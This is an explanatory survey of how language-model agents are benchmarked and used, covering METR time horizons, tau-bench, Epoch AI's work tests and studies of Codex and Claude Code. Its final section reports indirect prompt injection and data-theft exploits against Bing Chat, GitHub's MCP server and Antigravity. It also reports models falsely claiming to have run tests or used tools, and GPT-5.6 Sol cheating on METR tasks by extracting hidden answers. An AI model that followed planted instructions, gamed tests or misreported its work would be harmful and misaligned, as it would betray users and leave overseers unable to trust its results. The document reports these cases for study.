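Sinha and colleagues ran their experiment partly to contribute to a dispute about whether language models can plan. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who has worked on automated planning for decades, and his colleagues argued that the models cannot plan by themselves. A model trained on many plans can write something that looks like a plan, but it does not reliably check that each action will be possible at the point where the plan calls for it.

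Their best evidence came from puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of them, but almost none after the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words. The puzzles still had the same structure, and a conventional planning program solves both versions equally well. Kambhampati concluded that GPT-4 had relied on familiar wording. He proposed having a language model suggest plans and a separate, reliable program check them.

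Reasoning models weakened the first part of this argument. Later in 2024, the same research group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles and about half of the disguised ones. That is a large improvement, but a planner that relied only on the puzzles' structure would do equally well on both versions.

Another reply is that some apparent failures of planning are failures of execution. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and ten discs require at least 1,023. The models solved small versions but failed completely on larger ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the models' reasoning was partly an illusion.

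Sinha and colleagues reply that the models knew the method, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. A model would have to get each move right about 99.93% of the time to write out 1,023 moves without a mistake even half the time. When the Apple researchers supplied the method in the prompt, the results barely improved. That fits a failure to carry out the method better than a failure to find it, and a code runner can remove failures of execution.

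The running-sum test cannot show whether models plan well, because the researchers supplied the plan. In the earlier example, where two customers each order four lamps from a stock of five, an agent can carry out every step correctly and still promise eight lamps. More accurate steps would not prevent this. Kambhampati's positive proposal has held up better than his negative claim. For example, in Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a language model proposed the steps and a separate program checked them.

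### Chains of tool calls

Benchmarks of linked tool calls test planning and execution together, since the model has to choose the tools and fill in their arguments. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts seven public benchmarks into one format, with 6,163 conversations in total. In the main test, the model receives 20 tools for each conversation, including the ones it needs, some that look similar and five chosen at random.

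The benchmark compares the model's calls with a reference answer. For example, if a user wants a flight from Oslo to Rome on 4 May and a hotel in Rome, the reference answer has one call for each. The main measure, Strict Precision, is 1 if the model made the right number of calls and named the right tool in each, and 0 otherwise. Flexible Precision is the share of calls that named a right tool. Strict Parameter Accuracy is the share of calls in which both the tool and every argument were right.

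| Model's calls | Strict Precision | Flexible Precision | Strict Parameter Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both searches correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both searches, but the flight is for 5 May | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the flight search | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both searches correct, plus a look at the weather | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Strict Precision therefore checks the number and names of the calls but ignores their arguments. An agent gets full marks even if it searches for the wrong day, but no marks if it makes one harmless extra call. The benchmark also has a looser measure of arguments, which accepts text that overlaps enough with the reference. "Flight from Oslo to Rome on 5 May" could pass with the wrong date because it shares seven of its eight words with the correct request.

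With this scoring, Liang and colleagues report 93.0% Strict Precision on single-turn conversations for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they trained on about 390,000 examples. It scored higher than versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. But the researchers switched off reasoning in the commercial models where they could and otherwise used the companies' faster models, so those systems ran without the feature that made the largest difference in the running-sum experiment. Their own model had also been trained on the benchmark's format. The result shows that a small model can learn to pick the right tools very reliably, but not that it would complete more tasks than Claude.

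Scoring against a reference answer also makes little allowance for the repair cycle. In a real harness, an agent might call the wrong tool, read the error message and recover, and the user would still get the right flight. A model might also make an extra call to check the result, as a careful agent often should, and it would score 0 on Strict Precision.

The benchmark tau-bench, which the software company Sierra released in 2024, grades a model by the outcome of its task. The model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. It gets a set of rules and tools for reading and changing a database, while another language model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state. Any route to that state counts, including one where the model made mistakes and fixed them.

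The benchmark's other contribution was to repeat each task and measure how often the model succeeded every time. This measure, written pass^*k*, is the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a model made *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 75%, but pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass^8 is zero.

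Two models with the same average can have very different pass^8 scores. If a model always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, its average and its pass^8 are both 50%. A model with an even chance on every task also averages 50%, but its pass^8 is 0.4%. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks overall, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. GPT-4o is now very old, but the measure is still useful.

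Which number matters depends on who is using the system. WebGPT made 64 attempts at a question and kept the best, so it needed only one good attempt. A chat user can often do something similar by asking again. The shop owner whose agent sends a report every Monday needs every one to be right. If each report has a 98% chance of being right, the chance of a whole year without a mistake is 35%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

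METR's time horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, rather than by the number of calls. In the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then ran the models on the same tasks and calculated how the models' success depended on the human time.

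METR fits a curve of this form for each model:

Success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*₅₀)^β)

*T*₅₀ is again the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, a model should succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 10 hours, 50% of those that take 40 hours and 20% of those that take 160 hours. Ord's half-life model is based on the same data but has a different curve.

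METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, explained that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. The time people needed to complete a task predicted well whether agents would succeed at it. Models of that period completed almost all of the shortest tasks and failed most of the longest.

A time horizon of 40 hours refers to tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the model may finish them in far less time. Claude's 11-day run on Fermat's Last Theorem does not give it an 11-day horizon, because people have spent years on the same formalization. A model with a one-week horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for a week, because METR's tasks are separate problems with clear instructions, and the model fails half of them at this length.

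### How reliable the horizon figures are

The human times are less certain than a smooth curve suggests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, explains that METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. That leaves out failed attempts, and for tasks on which nobody succeeded, METR has to use an estimate. The reanalysis tested how much these choices matter:

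- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the error ranges around the horizons by 14%.
- Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.
- If the people whom METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole line on the chart up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the measured horizons understate how good the newest models are.

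METR assumes that doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early rise on METR's chart may have required less improvement in the models than it appears to show.

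Horizons are also harder to measure when tasks are long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model completed so many of the test's tasks that few were left to establish its limit, and METR had often estimated how long the longest tasks take people without timing anyone. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. If three experts each attempt 30 tasks of 40 hours, METR has to pay for 90 weeks of work.

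### The update of November 2026

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's title continues with the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. METR's first paper had found a doubling time of about seven months. At the new rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old one.

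The figures agree reasonably well with earlier ones. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of 12 hours. Seven months of growth at the new rate would raise that to about 46 hours, close to a work week, for a model released in September. In January, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Both comparisons are approximate because the tasks changed.

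Models are still much less reliable on tasks of this length. In METR's earlier data, 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter of 50% horizons. If that still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of 6 to 24 minutes, though few measurements support it that far out. For tasks that have to be right almost every time, such a model may not be able to do much more than what already fits in a chat.

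The models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed these tasks and was not surprised by the results.

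One likely cause is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score. METR's usual tasks are biased toward the same kind of work, because testing a model on it is also much easier. The time horizon may therefore be longest in the areas where companies can train most effectively.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested models on the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October 2026 round, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as employees do. Staff then judged the output using a list of requirements for each task and the standards they apply to one another.

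Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. The problem was visible in the results, so in terms of the repair formula, the agent had the signal it needed to fix the error but misunderstood it. An empty answer can have several causes, but an experienced researcher would probably have suspected the token limit.

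Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but made a chart with too much information, while a human designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run, which is closer to a failure of planning than of execution.

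In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. As with earlier models, none met the standard for employees.

That verdict partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. It had removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch removes every task that a model learns to do, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, however much work has moved to AI. Eleven tasks at one research organization are also a small sample of office work. The examples are more informative than the average score because they show mistakes that a benchmark with automatic checks would probably miss.

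### What the designs can separate

The tests differ in what the researchers control and in what they count as success.

| Test | What the model has to do | Who makes the plan | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | Look up and add numbers | The researchers | No wrong total |
| UniToolCall | Choose among 20 tools and fill in arguments | The model | Calls that match a reference answer |
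| tau-bench | Serve a customer under written rules | The model | The right final state of a database, preferably every time |
| METR's time horizon | Complete software tasks of different lengths | The model | A finished task, for half of the tasks of that length |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | Do the work of Epoch's staff | The model | Work that Epoch would accept from an employee |

Only the running-sum test isolates a cause of the drop in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the history while keeping the model, the words and the length the same, so the wrong answers must have caused the drop. They acknowledge that success on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. For example, a model could add 10,000 numbers correctly and still misread an empty result.

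In the more realistic tests, a score depends on the model, the harness and the choice of tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same small model solved 18 programming tasks with one harness and 6 with another. METR has used the simple ReAct loop as one of its harnesses. A simple harness makes it easier to attribute progress to the models, but the scores may understate what they can do in a product with better memory and checks. Some models also cheat on tests, which can inflate a score unless somebody reads the records.

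METR has also changed its harness. In January 2026, it moved from its own testing software to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute, and enlarged its set of tasks (METR, 2026). It recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the new figures mostly fell within the old error ranges. The 14 did not include GPT-3.5 and its predecessors, partly because they would have needed a substantially different harness for tool calls. METR therefore cannot test models that predate the first chat tools under the same conditions as the models of 2026, which a clean measurement of progress would require.

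The choice of tasks may matter most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI work inside their own companies. Naam did not have METR's measurements for these models and estimated them from Epoch's index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

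Naam concludes that real work is much messier than benchmarks. Epoch's results support this, but the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. An employee may give an agent a task that nobody could complete with the information provided, while a benchmark's designers try to remove such tasks. Naam discusses this objection. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on tasks that are possible, and its success follows METR's curve with β equal to 1. Its 80% horizon is then 10 hours. If 18% of the tasks it receives are impossible, its success rate can never exceed 82%, and its 80% horizon drops to one hour, although the model is as good as before. Impossible tasks would have to make up a little over 19% of the total to explain the whole 33-fold gap.

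## How people use tools and agents in practice

Usage logs, donated conversations and surveys show what people ask models to do, how long they let them work and when they step in, whereas benchmarks measure what a model can do without interruption. Most turns are short, even in products designed for long jobs, and a small share of users does much of the delegating.

### Tools in ordinary chat

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called a tool in the week before 11 June 2026. In Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, the share was 60.3%, so about two in five turns used no tool even though the product is built for taking actions. (This Codex is a different system from the model of the same name in the PAL experiment.)

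The conversations that Amani and colleagues collected give a lower figure for web search alone.

| Platform | Turns | Turns with a web search | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 690,754 | 42,273 | 6.1% |
| Claude | 64,354 | 1,696 | 2.6% |
| Grok | 53,840 | 3,004 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek | 36,020 | 1,730 | 4.8% |

These shares are averages over each user's whole history, including years when chatbots seldom searched. Search rates have risen on all four platforms. Questions about travel, weather, shopping and events lead to the most searches. The donors came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, so they may not be typical users.

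Claude's 2.6% search rate is far lower than the rate in the controlled test, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 of 1,000 prompts. But the test used a 2026 model, and half of its prompts came from ChatGPT conversations that had triggered a search. Search rates therefore depend on the mix of questions as well as the model.

Figures for code and images are vaguer. In the donated conversations, nearly all tool calls in ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek were searches by early 2026, while Claude's users still made noticeable use of other tools. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of messages from individual ChatGPT accounts concerned multimedia, and more than 10% did in Brazil and Colombia. The category covers making, analysing and finding media, so it includes questions about an uploaded photo that need no image generator. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT’s most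 popular features*, people seem to upload their own pictures to improve them more than they request entirely new ones.

Habits also change as people gain experience. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of task types is cumulative, so it can only go up. Still, some of a rise in tool use could come from users learning what to ask for rather than from changes in the model.

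### From ChatGPT to Codex

Johnston and colleagues compared three groups over 28 days, using automated classifiers so that no researcher had to read the messages.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The first row implies that the average individual Codex user generated at least 19 times as many tokens in Codex as the average individual user did in ChatGPT. Tokens measure the amount of text, though, and an agent writes a lot of code and tool calls that nobody reads. OpenAI's staff are also unusual users, since they have no usage limits and many work on the systems they use.

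People have begun to delegate larger jobs. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 80.6% of sampled individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person over 30 minutes, and 25.6% made at least one that would take over eight hours, a share that had grown nearly tenfold since January.

"At least one" makes such large requests sound more common than they are. If every user sent 100 requests and only three in 1,000 were that large, about 26% of users would still have made one. The share would also rise if people just sent more requests. A model estimated how long the tasks would take a person, and the figures count what people asked for, whether or not Codex completed it. The Next Web adds that all these numbers come from the company that sells Codex. Anthropic's studies of Claude have the same conflict of interest.

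### How long Claude Code runs

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that work independently for minutes or hours. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic measured how often this happens in Claude Code, its programming agent. It timed each turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and varied only between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled within weeks.

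The 99.9th percentile of turn length is so extreme that it depends heavily on who is using the product. Suppose 1% of heavy users' turns last longer than 45 minutes and nobody else's do. If heavy users' share of all turns grows from 5% to 10%, the share of turns over 45 minutes grows from 0.05% to 0.1%, which moves the 99.9th percentile up to 45 minutes even though no individual has changed their behaviour. An influx of beginners would lower it, and Anthropic suggests this as one reason for the fall after mid-January. It also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

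### Can models handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its argument is that the longest turns grew steadily. If better models were the only cause, the length of these turns should have jumped with each new release.

The steady growth in turn length suggests that something besides new models contributed, but the evidence is limited. The chart shows a seven-day average, and users may take weeks to try a new model on harder work, so even a sudden improvement could appear gradual. Anthropic also improves the product daily. The trend doesn't show whether the longer turns produced good work.

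Anthropic also cites its employees' use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded. The result is encouraging, but one would expect the same if the models had simply improved, without having had any unused ability before, and employees had interrupted them less in response.

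METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile of turn length was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a person would need. If Claude worked ten times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in 30 minutes, so in a 42-minute turn it could complete a task longer than the horizon.

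The five-hour horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate. At 80%, it would be between 50 and 75 minutes of human work, going by the ratio in METR's earlier data. Someone who needs a correct result has good reason to delegate tasks shorter than five hours.

Anthropic's data convincingly show that most Claude Code turns don't come close to the limit of what the system can do, since it can run for 45 minutes but usually stops after 45 seconds. They don't show that people restrict the agent too much, because many of those turns may be short simply because the request was small. To test this, Anthropic could randomly give some users more permissive settings and compare the quality of their finished work and the number of harmful actions with other users'.

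### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A beginner who checks every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

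The experienced group is also made up of unusually heavy users. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions by then, someone had to average about five a day. They may have trusted the agent more from the start, so the curve doesn't show that an ordinary user would change in the same way.

Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common cause, at 32%, was that the user wanted to add missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

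Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can partly recognize its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or poorly timed.

### Agents built by other companies

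Anthropic studied agents that other companies build on its models by analysing individual tool calls instead of whole sessions. Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 calls. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

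The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, where approving every step takes longer. Some form of it appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

The 0.8% figure is a share of individual calls rather than whole jobs. A job with 40 calls would have about a 27% chance of including at least one irreversible action if such actions were spread evenly, though they probably cluster in certain kinds of agents, such as those that answer customers. Anthropic cannot tell whether an action had real effects, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls, including apparent thefts of data, came from security tests.

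Nearly half of the tool calls Anthropic sampled were for software engineering. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, a programming agent that edits files hundreds of times counts far more than one that books a table with three calls.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

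A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, though sometimes over 100. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, the average rose to about 16.

The agent took more actions per prompt for users who seemed to know more about the task, about 5 for novices compared with 12 for experts. Much of this gap comes from other differences, such as the kind and value of the work. After adjusting for those, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert.

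Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

The model rated each user's expertise from the same transcript it used to judge success. It based the expertise rating partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes badly could make a competent person look like a novice. Anthropic compared similar tasks to reduce other sources of bias, but this doesn't remove the overlap between the two ratings.

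The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which programs start Claude Code without a person typing prompts. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Agents probably work with the least supervision in this kind of use, so the findings on how people and agents divide decisions apply to people working with an agent, not to agents that run on their own.

### Why companies limit the number of steps

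For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied people who build agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Of the 60 who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than 5.

These limits were mostly deliberate. Developers named reliability as their biggest difficulty, and many dealt with it by restricting what the agent could do. One team's agent for diagnosing faults could read the company's systems and write reports, but an engineer had to make any change. Another agent, which helped clinicians get insurance approval, always checked the coverage, reviewed the medical need and identified risks, in that order. Sixteen of the 20 teams used such predefined workflows, which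 Schluntz and Zhang would not call agents.

Short runs give errors fewer chances to compound, and most of these systems had no quick automatic check to catch mistakes during a run. The insurance agent's developers, for instance, might learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delayed approval.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their professional networks and AI events, and they caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The models have also improved a lot since 2025. The reasons for the limits may still apply after the percentages are out of date, especially where nobody can test the result automatically.

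### Tools that agents can install

Agents can act only through the tools they have. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the model. Human experts agreed with its choice for 81% of the tools they checked.

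Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over those 16 months, mainly because of general tools for operating a browser or a computer. Most action tools were for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions also grew quickly. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads.

Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Downloads are also only a rough measure of use, and each one includes every tool on the server, even those the agent never calls. The count usually excludes connectors inside chat apps. The data are therefore better evidence of what developers are trying out than of what agents routinely do, and Stein makes much the same point.

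### Newer figures and a randomized trial

Agent use kept growing during 2026, and the mix of users changed. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported over 5 million weekly users in June. About 20% were knowledge workers other than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Averages taken in January and December therefore describe different groups of users.

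The steepest growth was inside OpenAI. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued its researchers' use of coding agents at the prices that outside developers pay. Doubling every month would increase use about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend cannot last long. The data show how much people use agents when cost is hardly a constraint, but not how much useful work the agents do.

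*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomized trial, which can separate the effect of using an agent from differences between people who choose to use one and people who don't. Researchers recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. They also followed about 250 social scientists who had already adopted agents.

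The voluntary adopters of agents produced more research than non-adopters, but productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools, so a usage study could overstate the agents' effect. In the randomized comparison, the group with access had started 14% more empirical projects after six months but had not submitted or posted more papers.

Access to an agent changed daily work only moderately. In the group given access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group, and 34% used it to clean data, compared with 25%. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering people an agent, which is smaller than the effect of using one if many people ignore the offer. Six months is also a short time to finish a social science paper, so some of the additional projects may still lead to publications.

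## Reported failures and attacks

About 0.8% of the agent tool calls that Anthropic sampled looked irreversible. That figure doesn't show how a call goes wrong, but reports of individual failures usually give the cause. Some of these failures need only a single search in a chat, while others depend on an agent's access to accounts and files, or on hours of unsupervised work.

### Prompt injection through a web page

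A chatbot with a search tool reads text written by strangers, and the model may follow instructions in that text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of this danger in *Not what you've signed up for*. They called it indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never writes to the model directly. The attacker plants instructions where someone else's chatbot is likely to retrieve them, such as in a web page, an email or a code library.

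The attack worked on Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot based on GPT-4, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

The consequences depend on which tools the model has. With only a search tool, an affected model can still give a false summary, hide a source, recommend a fraudulent website or persuade the user to reveal personal information. Greshake and colleagues found that the model might even run further searches for evidence to support a planted claim. An assistant that reads and sends email could forward the instructions to the user's contacts, much as a computer worm spreads. If the harness saves notes between sessions, the instructions could return in a later, unrelated conversation.

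### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data. A chat application can send data out just by loading an image, because the model may have written the stolen text into the image's web address.

Ordinary chat products have had this problem since they first got tools. Willison's list of affected products starts with ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes Google Bard, Slack, Grok and Claude's phone app. The companies fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send data out. That stops the theft, but the model may still follow the planted instructions.

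In 2025, researchers found the same flaw in GitHub's official MCP server, which combined all three elements in one tool. Anyone can report a bug in a public software project, and an agent that read a malicious report could fetch information from the owner's private projects and publish it in a proposed change to the public one. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta altogether. Here, that could mean giving an agent that reads public bug reports no access to private projects. The attack relied on the agent's standing access to private data and didn't need a long run, since a single request to look at the latest reports could start it.

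More steps give an attacker more opportunities. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Text on a web page, too small for a person to notice, led Gemini to collect passwords and code from the user's files and send them out through a browser subagent. A chatbot that could only search and reply would not have had access to the files or the subagent.

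### False claims of tool use

A model can also mislead its user without an attacker. In April 2025, the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 said it had run code when it had not. AutoGPT had made similar false reports two years earlier. A model can write "I ran the tests and they passed" whether or not the harness ran anything, because that is a likely sentence at the end of a programming task.

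OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes two later tests of the same fault. In programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work, for example by making false claims about completed actions, checks and access to tools, four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In the other test, the models were given a task that would normally need a search, but had no search tool. Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. These ratios don't show how often either model misleads people in normal use, because OpenAI picked programming tasks likely to provoke false claims and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage them.

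Anthropic's models have also improved. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized Anthropic's June system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. A rate that high suggests that this test also used unusually hard cases.

In a chat, the user can ask for the output and may notice that there isn't any. In a long agent run, dozens of later steps can rely on a false report that a test passed, and a user who returns hours later may read only the final summary. The harness records every call, so software could catch the most obvious cases by checking whether any call ran the tests.

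### Cheating on long tasks

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover hidden tests.

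The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Counting those attempts as failures may also be too harsh, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

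METR believes that prompts and exact task wording also affect how often a model cheats, so the ranking may not hold in another harness. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, and OpenAI is unlikely to have used its review to exaggerate a finding that reflects badly on its own model.

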